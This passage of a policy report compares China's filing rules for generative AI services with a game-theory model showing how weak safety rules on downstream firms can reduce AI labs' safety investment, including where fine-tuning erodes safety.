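China has tried linking the firm's duties to the model it chooses. In March 2024 a national standards committee published a technical document requiring any company that built a public service on someone else's base model to use one registered with the authorities. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, reported that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this clause after objections from industry and experts, so that firms could fine-tune open models such as Llama 3. The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and its English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), has no such clause among the requirements for model safety.

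A service that offers generative AI to the Chinese public normally needs a full filing, which covers the model and its training. But an application that directly calls a model with a completed filing needs only a lighter registration with the local internet regulator. It must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filings and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Six months earlier the totals were 868 and 530, so registrations are growing faster than filings.

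Suppose the clinic firm wants to serve patients in Shanghai. Its position depends on what it does to the model:

- If it calls a filed model and adds only instructions and a search tool, it registers locally.
- If it runs an unfiled open model on its own servers, it normally needs a full filing.
- If it fine-tunes a filed model, it may need a full filing of its own.

China's rules set no numerical threshold for fine-tuning. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda, would look at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed in substance, whether the firm controls the model independently, and who is responsible for the output. Sabio, whose company sells help with filings, says in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that even LoRA can require a full filing if it creates a distinct model. The clinic firm's fine-tuning could give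 the firm duties over the model in China, though it would have to be 50,000 times larger to make the firm the model's provider in the EU.

Under the final standard, the company that provides the service must treat the safety of the output as one of the main measures of quality during training, check regularly for hidden backdoors, and reassess the model after important updates. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion and discrimination to endangering someone's health. The suggested test has at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum of 20 each for most of the non-political risks. If only 20 of 2,000 questions were about health, a model could fail all of them and still score 99%, so the score is weak evidence that a patient on warfarin would get a warning. However, the standard separately requires medical services to have protections suited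 to their risk.

The standard is formally voluntary, and CSET doubts that its stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive industry. The filing system has more force. A campaign that began in April 2026 prioritized missing filings and registrations, and in its first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents for violations of all kinds. Zhu and Lü describe a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its own app and was told to correct the mistake.

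The lighter procedure for firms that build on a filed model is the most useful feature for deciding who should carry the duty. These firms have much less to prove, which gives them a reason to choose a filed model and gives labs that want customers a reason to complete a filing. But the lighter procedure may discourage useful fine-tuning. If the clinic firm trained a filed model on a few dozen good replies about blood thinners, it could lose the lighter procedure for a change that made its product safer.

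### Why a weak rule on the firm can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) shows how regulating only the company closest to the patient could make the product less safe, even though that company knows how people will use it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their large suppliers, who can then relax their own checks.

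The argument takes the form of a game with a lab and a specialist, such as the clinic firm. It has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The lab decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share in fixed proportions.

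Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let a be the safety that the lab adds and b the safety that the specialist adds, so the finished product has safety a + b. Suppose the revenue equals that number, the companies split it equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds:

Lab's earnings = (a + b)/2 − a²

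Specialist's earnings = (a + b)/2 − b²

Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without any rules, an extra unit of safety brings the company that adds it half a unit of revenue. When the lab has added a units, more safety costs it 2a per unit, so it stops when 2a = 0.5, at a = 0.25. The specialist faces the same costs and revenue, so it also adds 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue less 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

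Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the lab can now leave all the safety work to the specialist. If the lab adds nothing, the specialist has to add the full 0.4 itself. The lab then earns half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. The specialist earns only 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, but that is still better than leaving the market.

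The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Lab earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the lab's model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the lab's model and 1 for the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

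Weak rules cause the damage. Laufer defines these as rules that require no more safety than the companies would have achieved anyway. In this example, safety falls if the minimum for the product is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the lab would lose more revenue by adding nothing than it would save.

A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety. With a minimum of 1, the lab adds just enough to stop the specialist from giving up and keeps all the profit. Such a rule might satisfy a regulator who cared only about safety, but few companies would want to be specialists.

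The last row, where each company adds 0.5, gives the two companies the highest total. A promise alone isn't enough to get them there. Once the lab has added 0.5, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its word. The lab would be left with 0.125. It expects this, so it doesn't add 0.5. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promise binding and leaves both better off.

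Regulating both companies helps only if the lab's minimum is high enough. If the lab had to add 0.1 and the product had to reach 0.4, the lab would cut its contribution to 0.1 and earn 0.19, still more than without rules. Safety would again be 0.4. A minimum of 0.25 for the lab, which is what it adds voluntarily, would prevent every such case. A lawmaker who isn't ready to demand more of labs could therefore still do some good by requiring them to maintain that level.

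### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with quadratic costs like these, some weak rule on the specialist backfires if both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The result covers cases where safety work lowers the cost of performance, where it doesn't affect that cost, and where the two mildly interfere with each other.

The example shows why. When the lab contributes 0.25, its last small step of safety costs as much as it earns. If a rule holds the product's safety just below 0.5, the lab can cut its contribution by two steps while the product's safety falls by only one, because the specialist has to make up the other. The lab therefore saves the cost of two steps and loses the revenue from only one.

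Rules can reduce safety even when the companies bargain over revenue. Laufer and colleagues ran 49,686 simulated games in which the companies chose how to split the revenue after learning the rules. The split maximized either the companies' total earnings, the product of their earnings, or the earnings of whichever company earned less. Under each of these three methods, at least one combination of rules reduced safety, but rules that applied only to the lab never did.

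None of this is evidence about real labs. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game doesn't evaluate any existing law or establish whether a government should use audits, taxes or liability. The EU's rules resemble the risky case in one respect, since the maker of an ordinary AI model mostly has to provide documents, while the firm selling a high-risk product will have to make it accurate. Whether that would weaken labs' safety work depends on how strict the accuracy requirement turns out to be and how well the game's assumptions fit the market.

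### Do buyers pay for safety?

In the game, a safer product earns more. Clinics would pay for a product that never gave dangerous advice, but they can't easily recognise one. A sales demonstration shows a product's tone and speed, but is unlikely to reveal that it leaves out a warning once in a hundred replies.

If buyers paid only a fifth as much for safety, the two companies would reach 0.1 without rules instead of 0.5. A minimum of 0.4 would then be strict, and only minimums between 0.075 and 0.1 would make things worse. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither company would add any, so no rule could reduce it. The risk that a minimum will backfire is therefore greatest in markets that already reward safety. In markets that don't, the companies also lose the good result in the last row of the table, because a safer product brings in no extra money to cover its cost.

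The lab's share of the revenue, δ, also matters, because the lab adds safety equal to δ/2. A lab that publishes its weights and earns nothing from the clinic firm would therefore add no safety in this game and have none to withdraw. But the Swiss institutions behind Apertus released a version trained to follow instructions, so labs have other motives, such as reputation and public service. The game also fits hosted services imperfectly, because Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting, and that fee doesn't depend on how much the clinics pay the firm.

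Liability can make up for some of the missing demand for safety. If the clinic firm has to pay for every serious bleed, a safer product is more profitable even when buyers can't tell that it's safer. But if a contract caps what the lab owes, most of that incentive doesn't reach the lab.

### More than two companies

Laufer and colleagues' detailed results cover one lab and one specialist, but they also illustrate a case with specialists in healthcare, law and finance. In that case, a safety minimum for the specialists alone made all three products less safe.

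A real lab may have thousands of customers, and a rule often covers only one industry. Suppose the lab in the worked example had the same costs but three otherwise identical customers: a medical firm, a law firm and a bank. Without rules, the lab would add 0.75, since the same work now earns revenue from three products, and each product would reach a safety of 1. If the regulator set a minimum of 0.9 for the medical product only, the lab would do best by cutting its contribution to 0.5. The medical product would fall to 0.9 and the other two to 0.75, so the weak medical rule would do the most harm to the customers of the law firm and the bank.

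The effect shrinks as the lab gains customers. If the regulator covered one of the lab's ten customers, the lab would cut its safety work by at most a tenth. A lab whose model is widely used is unlikely to neglect safety because of a rule that affects a few clinics, but it might if most of its customers faced similar rules at once.

Competition between labs would also help. In the two-company example, the specialist earns 0.04 with a lab that adds no safety and 0.1875 with one that still adds 0.25, so it would switch to the second. This requires the specialist to know how much safety each lab has added before it commits, as is assumed in the game. The clinic firm may have only the lab's documents and its own tests, so a duty to disclose test results could discourage labs from cutting back on safety even if the law set no minimum for the results.

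### When fine-tuning removes safety

The least realistic assumption is that the specialist can only add safety or leave it unchanged. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce safety, and experiments have found this happening with ordinary training data.

Suppose fine-tuning destroys half of whatever the lab adds. Without rules, the lab has less reason to invest, so it adds 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the product reaches only 0.3125. A weak rule on the specialist can still backfire, because with a minimum of 0.3 the lab again does best by adding nothing.

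The attractive rule in the last row of the table no longer works as intended. If the lab adds the required 0.5, fine-tuning leaves only 0.25, and the specialist has to add 0.75 to reach 1. That would cost it 0.5625, more than its half of the revenue. To keep the specialist in the market, the lab has to add 0.59. Safety then reaches 1, but the specialist earns nothing, compared with 0.094 without any rules. A regulator who didn't know how much safety fine-tuning removes could easily set minimums that drive small firms out of the market.

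Real losses vary between models rather than always being one half. The specialist in the game chooses its level of safety knowingly, but a real one usually doesn't know about these losses. The game also treats the two companies' work as interchangeable, but the clinic firm can't filter dangerous material out of pretraining that has already happened, and the lab can't read a patient's chart. A company has less opportunity to leave a job to the other when only it can do that job.

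These differences affect what a rule for labs should measure. A lab could meet a minimum standard with a model that behaves well on release but loses its warnings after one pass of fine-tuning on a customer's archive. A better rule would also test the model after fine-tuning on several ordinary datasets, including one of correct replies from a field such as medicine. Labs can probably influence the result, since some models withstand the same training data better than others. The clinic firm would still have to test its own product, but it could choose a model likely to keep its warnings after the training.
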